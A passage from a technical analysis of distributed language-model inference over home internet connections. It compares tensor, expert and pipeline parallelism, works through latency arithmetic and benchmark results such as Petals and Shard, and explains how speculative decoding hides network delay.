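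Geerling also ran the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models. The model ran slower as he added Macs with llama.cpp but faster with Exo, which reached 32 tokens per second on all four. This comparison is weaker evidence about the link, because llama.cpp lacked RDMA and also splits models by layers.

If the figures for DeepSeek V3.1 are comparable, they show roughly how long an exchange takes in practice. One Mac took 47 ms per token. With a perfect split, four Macs would have taken 12 ms, but they took 31 ms. Spread over 122 exchanges, the extra 19 ms come to about 150 µs each. The link itself accounts for some of this time. Hellas' *Bonus Round I* describes May 2026 tests of a Mac and a Linux machine joined by Thunderbolt, in which a round trip took about 10 µs for small messages and about 60 µs for 16 KiB, which is slightly larger than one of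 DeepSeek's activations. The rest is presumably software, including the handover between the graphics processor, which does the arithmetic, and the main processor, which runs the network.

If the same four Macs were in four homes and each exchange took 20 ms, they would spend 2.4 seconds per token on the network alone. This would limit them to about 0.4 tokens per second, while one such Mac with enough memory could generate 21.

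A newer demonstration, Apple's 2026 developer conference video *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, shows a larger speedup than Geerling's tests. Four Mac Studios run Qwen 3.6, a dense 27-billion-parameter model, at nearly three times the speed of one. The model and software differ from those in Geerling's tests, so the reason for the larger speedup is unclear. For tensor parallelism, Apple recommends cabling every Mac to every other so that no message passes through a third machine.

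None of this carries over to the internet. Apple's developer note *TN3205* says that RDMA over Thunderbolt works only between Macs joined directly by a cable and cannot route data, so four Macs need six cables. Even over cables, it is not fully dependable yet. *Project Report Bio AI Synergy FDI 2025* (2026), from the Romanian medical university UMFT, describes a cluster of four Mac Studios on which splitting by layers was the most stable mode. Tensor parallelism had intermittent faults, which the report attributes to bugs in exo and the transport software. Geerling, using prerelease versions, had to restart his cluster often enough that he was glad to have a script for it.

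Most developers of software for running models over the internet avoid splitting individual layers between sites. Chen and colleagues restrict tensor parallelism to graphics cards at the same site and send only the activations between blocks of layers over the internet. A home computer with two gaming cards could serve as a single stage, with the cards sharing the work inside each layer. Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?*, a summary of a talk on the volunteer-computing project Mesh LLM, says the project avoids tensor parallelism over the internet because the connections between members are too varied and unreliable.

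### Sending tokens to experts

Mixture-of-experts models seem suited to a different division of labor. Each token needs only a few experts, so the experts could be spread across many small machines, with only those the router picks running for that token. *Expert Kit*, a framework for ordinary networks, puts attention and the experts on separate machines. It reports that experts make up over 90% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. The remainder is less than 67 billion parameters, or 34 GB at 4 bits, which a well-equipped home computer could hold.

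But the router picks new experts in every layer, and only after the previous layer has finished, so the number of network exchanges again grows with the depth of the model. With one 20 ms round trip for each of Kimi K3's 92 mixture-of-experts layers, the network would add 1.8 seconds to every token, which limits the speed to about 0.5 tokens per second.

Here, unlike in tensor parallelism, upload speed also matters while the model generates its answer. Kimi K3 uses 16 experts per token. If they sit on 16 machines, the machine that runs attention must upload 16 copies of the activation, 224 KiB in total, in each layer. At BT's average upload speed that takes 26 ms, longer than the round trip, and raises the total to about 4.4 seconds per token. A gigabit line would cut this to 2 seconds, but no subscription would get it below 1.8 seconds.

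Each layer also has to wait for its slowest expert. If 1% of replies come late, a layer that waits for 16 machines has a 15% chance of a delay, and a token would be delayed at about 14 layers in Kimi K3. Some experts are used more than others, which makes the delays worse. *HarMoEny* (Doucet, Vos and colleagues, 2025) found that this imbalance can significantly increase latency even among the graphics processors of a single system, and it shifts tokens to idle processors to reduce it.

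Data centers use expert parallelism on a large scale. DeepSeek spreads 256 experts over 18 servers when it generates text, according to *Federation of Experts* (Abdurrahman, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls communication between experts a significant bottleneck even in data centers, and proposes reorganizing the experts into clusters to reduce it. The reorganization changes the model's design, so a pool could not simply apply it to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

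A pool could cut the traffic by putting all of a layer's experts on one machine, but that would split the model by layers again. *mesh llm* divides the experts so that no traffic crosses between machines while the model generates text.

### What sparse activation saves

Using only a few experts per token does save a lot of work. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* compares three models on the same eight small Macs, all at 4 bits:

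| Model | Parameters used per token | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 37 billion | 5.37 tokens/s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 3.89 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 0.88 |

DeepSeek V3, the largest model, was the fastest because the Macs had to read the fewest weights for each token. It uses about an eleventh as many weights per token as the 405-billion-parameter Llama but was only six times as fast, presumably because delays that don't depend on the number of weights took up a larger share of its time.

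The saving doesn't apply to memory, and it shrinks while the model reads a prompt, because different tokens use different experts. If Kimi K3's router chose experts evenly and at random, one token would use fewer than 2% of the experts in a layer, but a 200-token prompt would use about 97% of them.

Sparse activation doesn't remove any of the exchanges either, since their number depends on the number of layers. For computers linked over the internet, it mostly shortens the computing, which is the smaller part of the wait. If each layer needed one 20 ms round trip, a dense model with 92 layers and a model with 92 layers of experts would both spend 1.8 seconds per token on the network.

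## How fast is one conversation when each machine holds a block of layers?

Pipeline parallelism avoids the exchanges inside every layer that make tensor and expert parallelism slow over the internet. A token that would need well over a hundred exchanges under tensor parallelism may need only three or four hops between machines, or about twenty if the machines are small. The speed of a conversation therefore depends mainly on how many machines each token passes through and how far apart they are.

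### The time for one token

The machines work one after another, so their times add up:

```
time per token = computing time of all stages
               + latency of all hops
               + hops × activation size ÷ upload speed
```

Chen and colleagues use essentially this sum to decide how many layers each machine should hold, and they leave out any machine whose slow link would add more time than the machine saves.

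Adding machines doesn't reduce the computing time. GLM-5.3 uses about 20 GB of weights per token at 4 bits. Graphics cards that read 1 TB per second need a total of 20 ms to read them, whether two cards share the model or twenty, because each card waits for the one before it. Splitting a model even slows it a little. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single laptop, first whole and then as two or three pieces run in sequence. The split model was 11 to 15% slower, partly because smaller jobs keep a graphics chip less busy.

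The last term in the sum, upload time, is usually small. Uploading a 16 KiB activation, the size used in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, takes 6.6 ms at 20 Mbit/s. This delay is noticeable when there are many hops, but increasing bandwidth beyond roughly 100 Mbit/s saves almost no time.

Berenbaum and Venkatachalam tested this with two laptops on Wi-Fi. Halving the activation from 16 to 8 KB did not increase the speed, which went from 13.6 to 12.7 tokens per second. Cutting it to 4 KB raised the speed to 15.1 tokens per second but damaged the output. When asked for the capital of France, the model listed four European capitals. Rounding to 8 bits can work if the software scales small blocks of numbers separately. Petals does this, and Borzunov and colleagues noticed no effect on the text.

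The final hop can be slow if the last machine returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens, so the scores take up 513 KB at four bytes each, and sending them at 20 Mbit/s would take 205 ms per generated token. The last machine should instead choose the token itself and return only its number, or return the final activation and let the user's computer calculate the scores, as Petals does. In one test over a relay server, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam raised the total output of two conversations from 2.8 to 22.9 tokens per second by returning only the best token and its probability. Both runs used speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead.

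### Fewer and larger machines

The memory of each machine determines how many machines the model needs, and therefore the number of hops. If the user's own computer holds no layers, a chain of *N* machines has *N* + 1 hops: one to the first machine, *N* − 1 between machines and one back to the user. The table applies this to GLM-5.3, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up 372 GB at 4 bits per weight. The table uses 15 ms per hop, a little more than the 10 ms between two homes in the same region, because some members will live farther apart.

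| Machines | Weights on each | Hops | Latency per token | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 cards of 16 GB | 12 GB | 32 | 480 ms | 2.1 tokens/s |
| 19 cards of 24 GB | 20 GB | 20 | 300 ms | 3.3 |
| 14 cards of 32 GB | 27 GB | 15 | 225 ms | 4.4 |
| 6 cards of 96 GB | 62 GB | 7 | 105 ms | 9.5 |
| 2 desktop computers of 256 GB | 186 GB | 3 | 45 ms | 22 |

These limits exclude computing and upload time. With 20 ms of computing, the 19 cards would reach 3.1 tokens per second and the six large cards would reach 8. If every member also uploaded at only 20 Mbit/s and activations were 16 KiB, the 19 cards would drop to 2.2 tokens per second. Upgrading every connection to gigabit fibre would then add less than one token per second, while switching to the six larger cards would add more than three, even on the slow connections.

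Using fewer machines can also make up for distance. The six large cards could be 43 ms apart on average, which allows for some ocean crossings, and still match the speed of 19 small cards in one region. The 19 cards would need hops of 9 ms or less to reach 5 tokens per second, and about 0.7 ms to reach 30, a delay that is hardly possible between separate homes.

The cards in the table have some memory left free for the KV cache. Five 96 GB cards could hold the weights, but a sixth leaves more room for long conversations. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off. If a pool reserves memory for more simultaneous conversations, each machine holds fewer layers, so every conversation passes through more machines and runs more slowly.

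Compressing the weights lets each machine hold more layers, which shortens the chain. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated in *PETALS* that BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from the research project BigScience, would need 44 servers with 8 GB of graphics memory each at 16 bits per weight. At 8 bits it would need 22, which halves the latency.

The number of hops grows quickly for the largest models. Kimi K3's layers average almost 17 GB, so a 24 GB card can hold only one, and the model needs a chain of 93 cards. That chain has 94 hops, which limits it to 0.7 tokens per second. A 96 GB card with 80 GB free can hold four layers, so the pool would need only 24 of them, and the limit would rise to 2.7 tokens per second.

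### Shorter routes

The count of *N* + 1 hops assumes that each machine sends its result straight to the next. In the basic version of Petals, every result goes back to the user's computer, which forwards it to the next machine, so each machine adds a full round trip. With the 19 cards, each token then takes 38 one-way trips instead of 20, and the speed limit falls from 3.3 to 1.8 tokens per second. Passing the finished token back along the whole chain adds nearly as much delay.

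Borzunov and colleagues recommend that each server send its result to the next server and the user at the same time. The user's computer uses its copy only if a server fails and has to be replaced, so the next server can start work before that copy arrives. A pool can save one more hop if the last machine sends the chosen token directly to the first, which can then start on the next token before the user receives the current one. With 19 machines, this shortens the loop to 19 hops and raises the limit to 3.5 tokens per second.

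The order of the machines also affects speed. Suppose seven of 14 machines are in Europe and seven in North America, with 10 ms between neighbors on the same continent and 40 ms across the ocean. If the European machines hold the first half of the layers and the American ones the second half, each token crosses the ocean twice, and network delay adds 200 ms. If the blocks alternate between continents, each token crosses 14 times, and the delay is 560 ms.

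Software can find a fast route through the machines. Petals measures the delay to each server, adds the server's computing time and looks for the fastest chain that covers all the layers. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also plan where to place the layers. Their scheduler keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few stages as possible, because they found that sending data between machines can take much longer than the computing being divided. Every machine reports its current speed and delays every one or two seconds, and the scheduler picks the fastest chain for each new request. With 256 graphics cards, this choice took less than 7 ms.

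With better planning, Sun and colleagues cut inference times by 60 to 80% compared with Petals' own method, in experiments and simulations with servers in different places. They attribute this partly to shorter routes and partly to better use of memory, which led to fewer out-of-memory errors and a shorter wait for the first token.

### What Petals achieved in 2023

The best-known measurements come from Borzunov and colleagues, who ran BLOOM with 8-bit weights and varied the network between the servers. BLOOM is a dense model with 70 layers. The table gives tokens per second for each user on simulated 100 Mbit/s links:

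| Servers | Users | Round trip under 5 ms | Round trip of 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A100 data-center cards (80 GB) | 1 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 12 virtual servers, made by dividing A100s | 1 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| 10 RTX 3090 gaming cards (24 GB) | 10 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

Bandwidth made little difference. With the three A100s, a 1 Gbit/s network gave 1.71 tokens per second instead of 1.66.

The latency formula fits the first row well. With three servers and a user, each token requires four one-way trips of 50 ms, or 200 ms in total. The measured time per token rose by 211 ms, from 602 to 813 ms. Llama 2 70B on three smaller cards slowed from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens per second, which is 200 ms more per token.

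The ten gaming cards were much slower than the formula predicts. Eleven trips of 50 ms should have added 550 ms per token, or 1 second if all traffic had gone through the user, but the measured time rose by 2 seconds. The cause is unclear. The ten simultaneous users may have contributed, but they were also present in the run with short delays. Whatever the cause, a real pool can be slower than a calculation from ping times suggests.

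Borzunov and colleagues also tested 14 real servers in private homes and university labs across Europe and North America. The machines had gaming and workstation graphics cards and internet connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s, and four needed a relay because they were behind firewalls. Together they produced 0.83 tokens per second, so a 500-token reply would take about 10 minutes. That is impressive for a model that none of the machines could hold alone, but it is far below reading speed.

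For comparison, the same study ran BLOOM on three A100s in one server, joined by NVLink, and got only 2.46 tokens per second, or 407 ms per token. An A100 can read its memory at about 2 TB per second, so reading BLOOM's 176 GB of weights should have taken about 88 ms. More than three quarters of the time therefore went to something else.

Most of it was probably software overhead. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on eight A100s at 4.18 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and 3.95 with 8-bit weights. If reading the weights from memory had been the limit, halving their size should have made the model faster. The 8-bit method they used handles unusually large numbers separately at 16 bits, which adds work at every step.

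A pool could therefore run faster today than Petals' results suggest, but latency would take up a larger share of the time. With the three A100s, 200 ms of network delay was only a quarter of the time per token because computing was so slow. If computing took 20 ms, the same network would allow about 4.5 tokens per second, more than three times Petals' speed, but network delay would be 91% of the time per token.

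BigScience's *Petals* website has since advertised higher speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B, a model about as large as BLOOM. These are best-case speeds, and the site doesn't describe the hardware or network used, so they are hard to compare with the 2023 tests.

### Newer measurements

Berenbaum and Venkatachalam measured more recent software with added network delays. They split Llama 3.1 8B across two or three Intel laptops and generated one token at a time, without guessing ahead:

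| Added delay per hop | 2 laptops | 3 laptops |
|---|---|---|
| none (Wi-Fi) | 14.5 tokens/s | 12.5 tokens/s |
| 10 ms | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| 50 ms | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 ms | 2.8 | 2.0 |

One laptop could run this small model alone at 24.5 tokens per second, so splitting it was useful only as a test. In a slightly faster run without added delay, a token took 61 ms on two laptops. Of that, the two graphics chips took 42 ms, software overhead 13 ms and the Wi-Fi round trip only 6 ms. At 100 ms per hop, the network took most of the time.

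The results for three laptops fit the formula closely if each token made four one-way trips. At 100 ms per trip, that would add 400 ms, and the increase was 418 ms. Three laptops in a loop need only three trips, so sending the token directly from the last to the first would have saved about 100 ms and raised the speed from 2.0 to roughly 2.5 tokens per second. With two laptops, two trips should have added 200 ms, but the increase was 292 ms. The two columns come from different simulation methods, which may explain why one fits better.

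The same study includes a model too large for any one of its machines. Four PCs in Intel's cloud ran Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits and produced 1.74 tokens per second, or one every 575 ms. Their messages went through a relay near Seattle, and a round trip between machines took about 32 ms. If each token went down the chain and back, it made six one-way trips, which would account for roughly 100 ms. Reading the 36 GB of weights from memory would take longer, at least 260 ms per token, because these PCs can read at most about 137 GB per second. That would keep them below 4 tokens per second even with no network delay.

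*Prima.cpp* reports a similar speed inside a single home. Four household devices linked by Wi-Fi ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 674 ms per token, about 1.5 tokens per second. The devices didn't have enough memory for the whole model, so they loaded parts of it from disk. For dense models of this size on ordinary computers, slow memory can limit speed as much as the internet does.

Large desktop computers and mixture-of-experts models do better on both counts. In an online discussion of *mesh llm*, one of its developers reported 16 tokens per second for a Qwen model that has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token. He ran it on two computers in his home lab, with a simulated latency of 5 ms and some random variation. He also reported about 10 tokens per second for GLM 5.2 on two Mac Studios, with most weights stored at 2 bits and without the model's built-in method for predicting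 several tokens at once.

Two machines need only two hops if the user sits at one of them. If the simulated 5 ms applied to each hop, raising it to 15 ms would add 20 ms per token and slow the Qwen model from 16 to about 12 tokens per second. The developer says splitting works quite well at the delays found within a metropolitan area but is "not super fast" across the world. These figures are informal and come from someone working on the project, but they are plausible and suggest that two or three large home machines in one region can generate text faster than people read.

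### Long prompts

The speeds so far leave out prefill. Sun and colleagues calculate it separately, as the time to the first token:

```
total time = time to first token + (answer length − 1) × time per later token
```

With a short prompt, the first part hardly matters. On Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's two laptops, the first token came after 0.12 seconds for a prompt of eight tokens and 0.79 seconds for a long one, and most of that time was computing. But their laptops were on a fast local network. Between homes, each machine has to upload an activation for every token of the prompt. At 16 KiB per token, one upload takes:

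| Upload speed | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbit/s | 13 s | 66 s | 11 min |
| 70 Mbit/s | 3.7 s | 19 s | 3.1 min |
| 1 Gbit/s | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | 13 s |

In a chain of 19 machines, the activations must cross 18 links. The user can send the prompt to the first machine as text, which adds very little data. If every machine waited for the complete prompt before starting, a 10,000-token prompt would take about 20 minutes to get through the chain at 20 Mbit/s.

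The machines can avoid most of this delay by working on the prompt in pieces. A token's activation depends only on the tokens before it, so the first machine can send the first 100 tokens onward and start on the next 100 while the second machine processes the first batch. With 100 pieces and 18 links, the last piece arrives after 117 steps of 0.66 seconds each, or 77 seconds. Smaller pieces bring the total closer to 66 seconds but never below it, because every machine still has to upload the activations for the whole prompt.

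This reverses the priorities for building a pool, because fast uplinks matter more for processing the prompt than having few machines. Six large cards would take 68 seconds for the same prompt, hardly less than 19 small ones. A single slow uplink can delay the whole pool. If 17 of the links run at 1 Gbit/s and one at 20 Mbit/s, the slow one still takes 66 seconds for the prompt, although it would add only 6 ms to each token of the answer.

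Petals' tests show the same contrast. When Borzunov and colleagues cut the bandwidth between the ten gaming cards from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s, generation slowed by only 10%, from 1.17 to 1.05 tokens per second. They also had the servers process batches of 64 texts with 128 tokens each, which sends data in bulk much as a long prompt does. The same cut in bandwidth slowed this processing from 131 to 28 tokens per second for each user. At that rate, 10,000 tokens would take six minutes.

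Compression is much more useful here than during generation. Rounding activations to 8 bits halves the upload. Chen and colleagues developed a lossless method that stores the two bytes of each 16-bit number separately, because the first byte is more repetitive and compresses better. It reduced activations to 46% of their original size in one test but only to 75% in another. Those reductions would cut the 66 seconds for the 10,000-token prompt to between 30 and 49.

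This delay occurs only once for each piece of text, as long as the same machines keep their KV caches. A follow-up question requires uploads only for its own tokens and any earlier ones not yet in the caches. The prompt's share of the total time depends on the task. If a user asks the 19-card pool for a 100-token summary of a 10,000-token document, reading the document takes about 77 seconds at 20 Mbit/s and writing the summary takes about 45. An agent that reads 200,000 tokens of files and writes 50,000 would spend at least 22 minutes on uploads and more than six hours on writing.

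## Can guessing several tokens ahead hide the network delay?

In a chain of home machines, network latency can take up most of the time for each token. Besides using fewer machines and shorter routes, a pool can use speculative decoding to try to get more than one token from each trip through the chain. A much smaller model, called the draft model, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass.

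### One round of guessing

A language model can check several guesses in one pass, just as it reads a prompt, because the tokens already exist. *PipeSD* (2026), a study of speculative decoding between small devices and the cloud, calls each cycle of guessing and checking a round. In a pool of home computers, a round could go like this:

1. The draft model, on the user's own computer, writes four guesses one after another.
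2. The user's computer sends them down the chain together with the latest confirmed token.
3. The large model works out, for every position, which token it would have written there.
4. The user's computer compares the two versions from left to right. It keeps the guesses up to the first mismatch, where it takes the large model's token instead.
5. Each machine deletes the rejected tokens from its KV cache, and the next round starts.

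Suppose each word is one token, the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the draft model guesses "the city of Lyon". The large model produces the same first three words but has "Paris" as the fourth, so the trip yields four tokens. If all four guesses had been right, it would have yielded five, because the large model also computes the token after the last guess. With a wrong first guess, the trip would have yielded one token, as in ordinary decoding, and the user would have lost little more than the drafting time.

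### Why the text does not change

With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. It keeps a guess only if the large model would have picked the same token, so the final text is the same as without a draft model.

Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, which requires a more careful rule for accepting guesses. If the large model gives a guess the probability *p* and the draft model gave it *q*, the software accepts the guess with probability *p* ÷ *q*, or always if *p* is larger. If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model considers more likely than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference.

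For example, suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, while the draft model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%. The software accepts three quarters of the draft model's "yes" guesses, so "yes" appears 60% of the time. It replaces the other quarter with "no", which raises "no" from 20% to 40%. Both figures now match the large model's probabilities. *Delay-Adaptive Speculation Control for Low-Latency Edge-Cloud LLM Inference* (2026) notes that this match is proven for any draft model.

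A bad draft model therefore reduces speed but not quality. *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8*, the page for a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, describes a case where a faulty index file left the drafting part of the model without its trained weights. The main model accepted only 0.1% of the guesses. The answers were still correct, but there was no speedup.

### Why guessing gains more on a slow network

If the large model confirms each guess with the same probability α, called the acceptance rate, a round with *k* guesses yields on average:

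```
tokens per trip = (1 − α^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − α)
```

| Acceptance rate | 4 guesses | 8 guesses | 16 guesses | Unlimited guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 20 |

*WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) reports acceptance rates of 75 to 80% when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model guessed tokens for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The formula treats guesses as independent, which is only roughly true. In *WANSpec*'s rounds of two guesses, the first was right 80% of the time, and when it was, the second was right 83% of the time.

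Guessing saves more time the longer a trip takes compared with a guess. Suppose a guess takes 13 ms and the acceptance rate is 80%. On a single fast machine where a pass of the large model takes 20 ms, two guesses and a check take 46 ms and yield 2.4 tokens on average. This raises the speed only from 50 to 53 tokens per second. In a pool where a trip takes 300 ms, eight guesses and a check take 404 ms and yield 4.3 tokens on average, which raises the speed from 3.3 to 10.7 tokens per second.

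Data centers use speculative decoding with very fast draft models and few guesses. Red Hat (2026) tested it on gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, with up to 200 requests at once. According to a summary on daily.dev, total output rose by 10 to 21%, and two or three guesses worked best, while a fourth guess added more work than it saved. Over the internet, a much slower draft model and many more guesses can still be worthwhile.

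The draft model has to be close to the computer that receives the large model's results. Martin and Dogar ran it in a different data center from the large model, mainly to free up expensive hardware. After a wrong guess, the draft model needs a full round trip to learn the right token and send a new guess. In their simulations, remote drafting saved time only when the round trip took roughly 20 ms or less, even when the draft model prepared alternatives for uncertain tokens.

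### Guessing without waiting

In the scheme so far, the draft model stops after a few guesses and waits for the result. It could instead keep guessing while the earlier guesses are still moving through the chain. *PipeInfer* (Butler, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this on clusters of ordinary computers. The system also cancels work on everything that followed a wrong guess. It generated text 1.5 to 2.15 times as fast as ordinary speculative decoding on the same kind of pipeline. The gains were largest with poor draft models, for which canceling useless work matters most.

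A simple estimate shows what continuous guessing can achieve over the internet. Let *d* be the time the draft model needs per token and *L* the time for one trip around the ring, from the user's computer through all the machines and back. As long as the guesses are right, confirmed tokens come back as fast as the draft model writes them, one every *d*. After a wrong guess, everything behind it in the ring is useless, and it takes a full trip to refill the ring. A share of 1 − α of the tokens causes this delay, so on average:

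```
speed ≈ 1 ÷ (d + (1 − α) × L)
```

This is a back-of-the-envelope formula and not a result from any of the studies. It assumes that every machine can keep up with the draft model. With *d* = 13 ms, it gives the following speeds in tokens per second:

| | L = 100 ms | L = 300 ms | L = 600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 80% acceptance | 30 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 43 | 23 | 14 |
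| 95% | 56 | 36 | 23 |

At 300 ms, stopping after every eight guesses would give only 11, 15 and 18 tokens per second for the same three acceptance rates.

On a long ring, the acceptance rate (α) matters most. Guessing can multiply the speed by at most 1 ÷ (1 − α), however fast the draft model is. That limit is 5 at 80% acceptance and 20 at 95%. Raising the rate from 80% to 90% helps about as much as halving the delay.

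Guessing ahead wastes work when a guess is wrong. With a 300 ms ring, the draft model sends out about 23 more guesses before the rejection reaches it, and the machines process all of them even though they will be discarded. At 90% acceptance, only about 30% of the tokens that enter the ring end up in the text. This doesn't matter to a single user whose machines would otherwise sit idle, but it uses up capacity that could serve other people.

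Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in a data center in *Speculative Pipeline Decoding*. They split small Qwen models into eight stages on eight chips. Each stage handled a different token of the same text, and a ninth chip guessed the next token at every step. This made the models 2.5 to 2.7 times as fast as on a single chip. The estimate above gives 3.1 times for eight stages and 80% acceptance, before software overhead. With 16 stages, the overhead of each step kept the measured speed well below the theoretical speed.

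This draft model guesses well because it uses the large model's activations, including those for tokens the large model is still processing. In a pool of home computers, each machine would have to send these activations to the draft model over the internet. They would arrive late and take up upload capacity, so some of the advantage would probably disappear.

### What Shard achieved

In June 2026, leyten's *Shard*, an open-source program for running models across the internet, reached about 30 tokens per second with GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model the same size as its successor, GLM-5.3. The model ran on six RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards in different places, including Nevada, Texas, Minnesota, Missouri and Utah. Each card held 13 of the model's 78 layers, at about 4 bits per weight. The six cards have 576 GB of memory in total, just above the 558 GB minimum that *GLM 5.2*, a setup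 guide for the serving program vLLM, lists for Nvidia's 4-bit version.

A seventh card, in Washington state, served as the coordinator. It ran the 9-billion-parameter draft model, GLM-4-9B, and held none of the large model's layers. Round trips between neighboring machines took 22 to 75 ms.

The first version generated one token per trip, and leyten measured the speed after each change:

| Change | Tokens/s | Gain |
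|---|---|---|
| One token per trip | 1.87 | |
| The draft model guesses several tokens | 1.99 | 6% |
| The last machine replies directly to the coordinator (7 hops instead of 12) | 2.94 | 48% |
| Many groups of guesses travel at the same time | 16.6 | 5.6 times |
| The draft model runs faster | about 30 | 1.8 times |

Ordinary speculative decoding barely helped, which is surprising given the arithmetic above. The draft model was slow then, at about 50 ms per guess, so eight guesses would have taken 400 ms. Checking the guesses may also have been slow, because several tokens together use more of the model's experts than one does. If Kimi K3's router chose experts independently for each token, eight tokens would use about 7.5 times as many experts as one.

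The large jump came from continuous guessing. Afterwards, the network took only about 5% of the time and the draft model took 94%. By recording the draft model's GPU commands once and replaying them, as data-center software also does, leyten cut the time per guess from 49.7 to 13.1 ms. A recording always repeats the same steps, but the draft model has to go back whenever a guess is wrong, so leyten kept the cache at a fixed size and changed only a number that marks the current position. New tokens then overwrite the rejected ones.

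The project's description gives no prompts or acceptance rates, but an estimate suggests a range for the acceptance rate. At 30 tokens per second, each token takes 33 ms. Drafting takes 13 ms, leaving an average of 20 ms per token for delays from wrong guesses. The seven hops take between 80 and 260 ms in total, and the cards need some time to compute. If a full trip around the ring takes 150 to 300 ms, the acceptance rate would have to be 87 to 93%. Starlog's *Shard*, an article about the project, reports about five tokens per trip, which would mean a rate of only about 80%. However, the article also gives the wrong size for the model.

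A rate near 90% is plausible because the draft model is much larger than the one Martin and Dogar used. Predictable text, such as code, would also raise the rate. At 80%, the same pool would reach only 14 to 23 tokens per second.

### The same method on gaming cards

The next day's run used cheaper hardware. Three RTX 4090 gaming cards with 24 GB each, in different states, ran gpt-oss-120B at about 40 tokens per second. This time most of the gains came from a shorter ring:

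| Set-up | Tokens/s |
|---|---|
| Before continuous guessing | about 18 |
| Continuous guessing, 4 machines | 25.8 |
| 3 machines with 12 layers each | 28.8 |
| Coordinator moved closer to the other machines | about 40 |

The last change was to move the coordinator closer to the other machines, which were on the far side of the country. It can be anywhere because it holds no layers of the large model. The move cut the time around the ring from 174 to 102 ms.

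These two ring times give rough values for the missing acceptance rate and draft time. The time per token fell by 9.7 ms when the ring became 72 ms shorter, so according to the formula about 13% of the guesses were wrong and about 87% were accepted. The draft time would then be about 11 ms per token. Both the acceptance rate and the draft time are close to those for GLM-5.2. Two measurements can't confirm a formula with two unknowns, but implausible values would have counted against it.

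### What these speeds depend on

Shard runs GLM-5.2 a little slower than commercial services do, but about 16 times as fast as the same machines did without guessing. A home pool can therefore be usable even if its machines aren't all in one city. This speed depended on several conditions, though.

- Shard handles one request at a time, so 30 tokens per second is also the total output of seven expensive cards.
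- It uses greedy decoding, which is easier to predict than random sampling.
- Every machine needs an open port, which means that other computers can connect to it directly. Most home routers block this by default, and leyten had not yet built a way around it.
- If one machine fails, the conversation stops. Recovery from failures was only on the project's to-do list.
- The RTX PRO 6000 is a professional card with 96 GB of memory that costs thousands of dollars, and few households own one.

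*Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that speculative decoding made Llama 3.1 8B run 3.6 times as fast on math problems with greedy decoding, but only 2.5 times as fast with ordinary sampling. Shard's speed would probably fall too if it sampled tokens the way most chatbots do.

It is also unclear whether any of the cards were in homes. The description lists states and separate internet addresses, but it would fit rented machines equally well, and those usually have steadier connections than households. A later listing, SourcePulse's *shard*, gives the same two speeds and shows no code changes for two months, so development seems to have stalled.

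### Two other attempts

Song and colleagues built speculative decoding into Parallax, the program for decentralized pools by Tong, Jiang and colleagues. They describe the benefit with a short calculation. If *N* machines each pass on their results with a delay of *t₁*, and *t₀* is the computing time per token, then *k* tokens take:

```
one at a time:  k × (t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁)
checked together:  k × t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁
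```

With six machines, 30 ms per hop and 20 ms of computing per token, four tokens would take 680 ms one at a time and 230 ms together, about a third as long. The 230 ms figure is probably slightly high because it counts the full computing time for each token, and checking four tokens together usually takes less time than generating them separately. Both figures leave out the hop back to the user.

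Song and colleagues measured speedups of up to 2.56 times on programming tasks and 2.59 times on math problems. They used models with 8 billion parameters on data-center chips, joined by a 100 Gbit/s InfiniBand network that has very little delay. The speedups therefore come mostly from saved computing and are weak evidence of how much internet delay the method can hide. Shard's runs are better evidence of that.

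The second idea was to relax the check. The software looks for tokens that matter for the meaning, such as numbers and function names, and checks these strictly. For the others, it shifts the large model's probabilities partway towards the draft model's, so it accepts more guesses. The output may then differ from what the large model would have written. On programming tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 85.4% of the problems on its own and 84.8% with the setting that gave the 2.56-fold speedup. The loosest setting is a poor choice for most users, because it lowered the share solved to 79.9% and raised the speedup only to 2.59 times.

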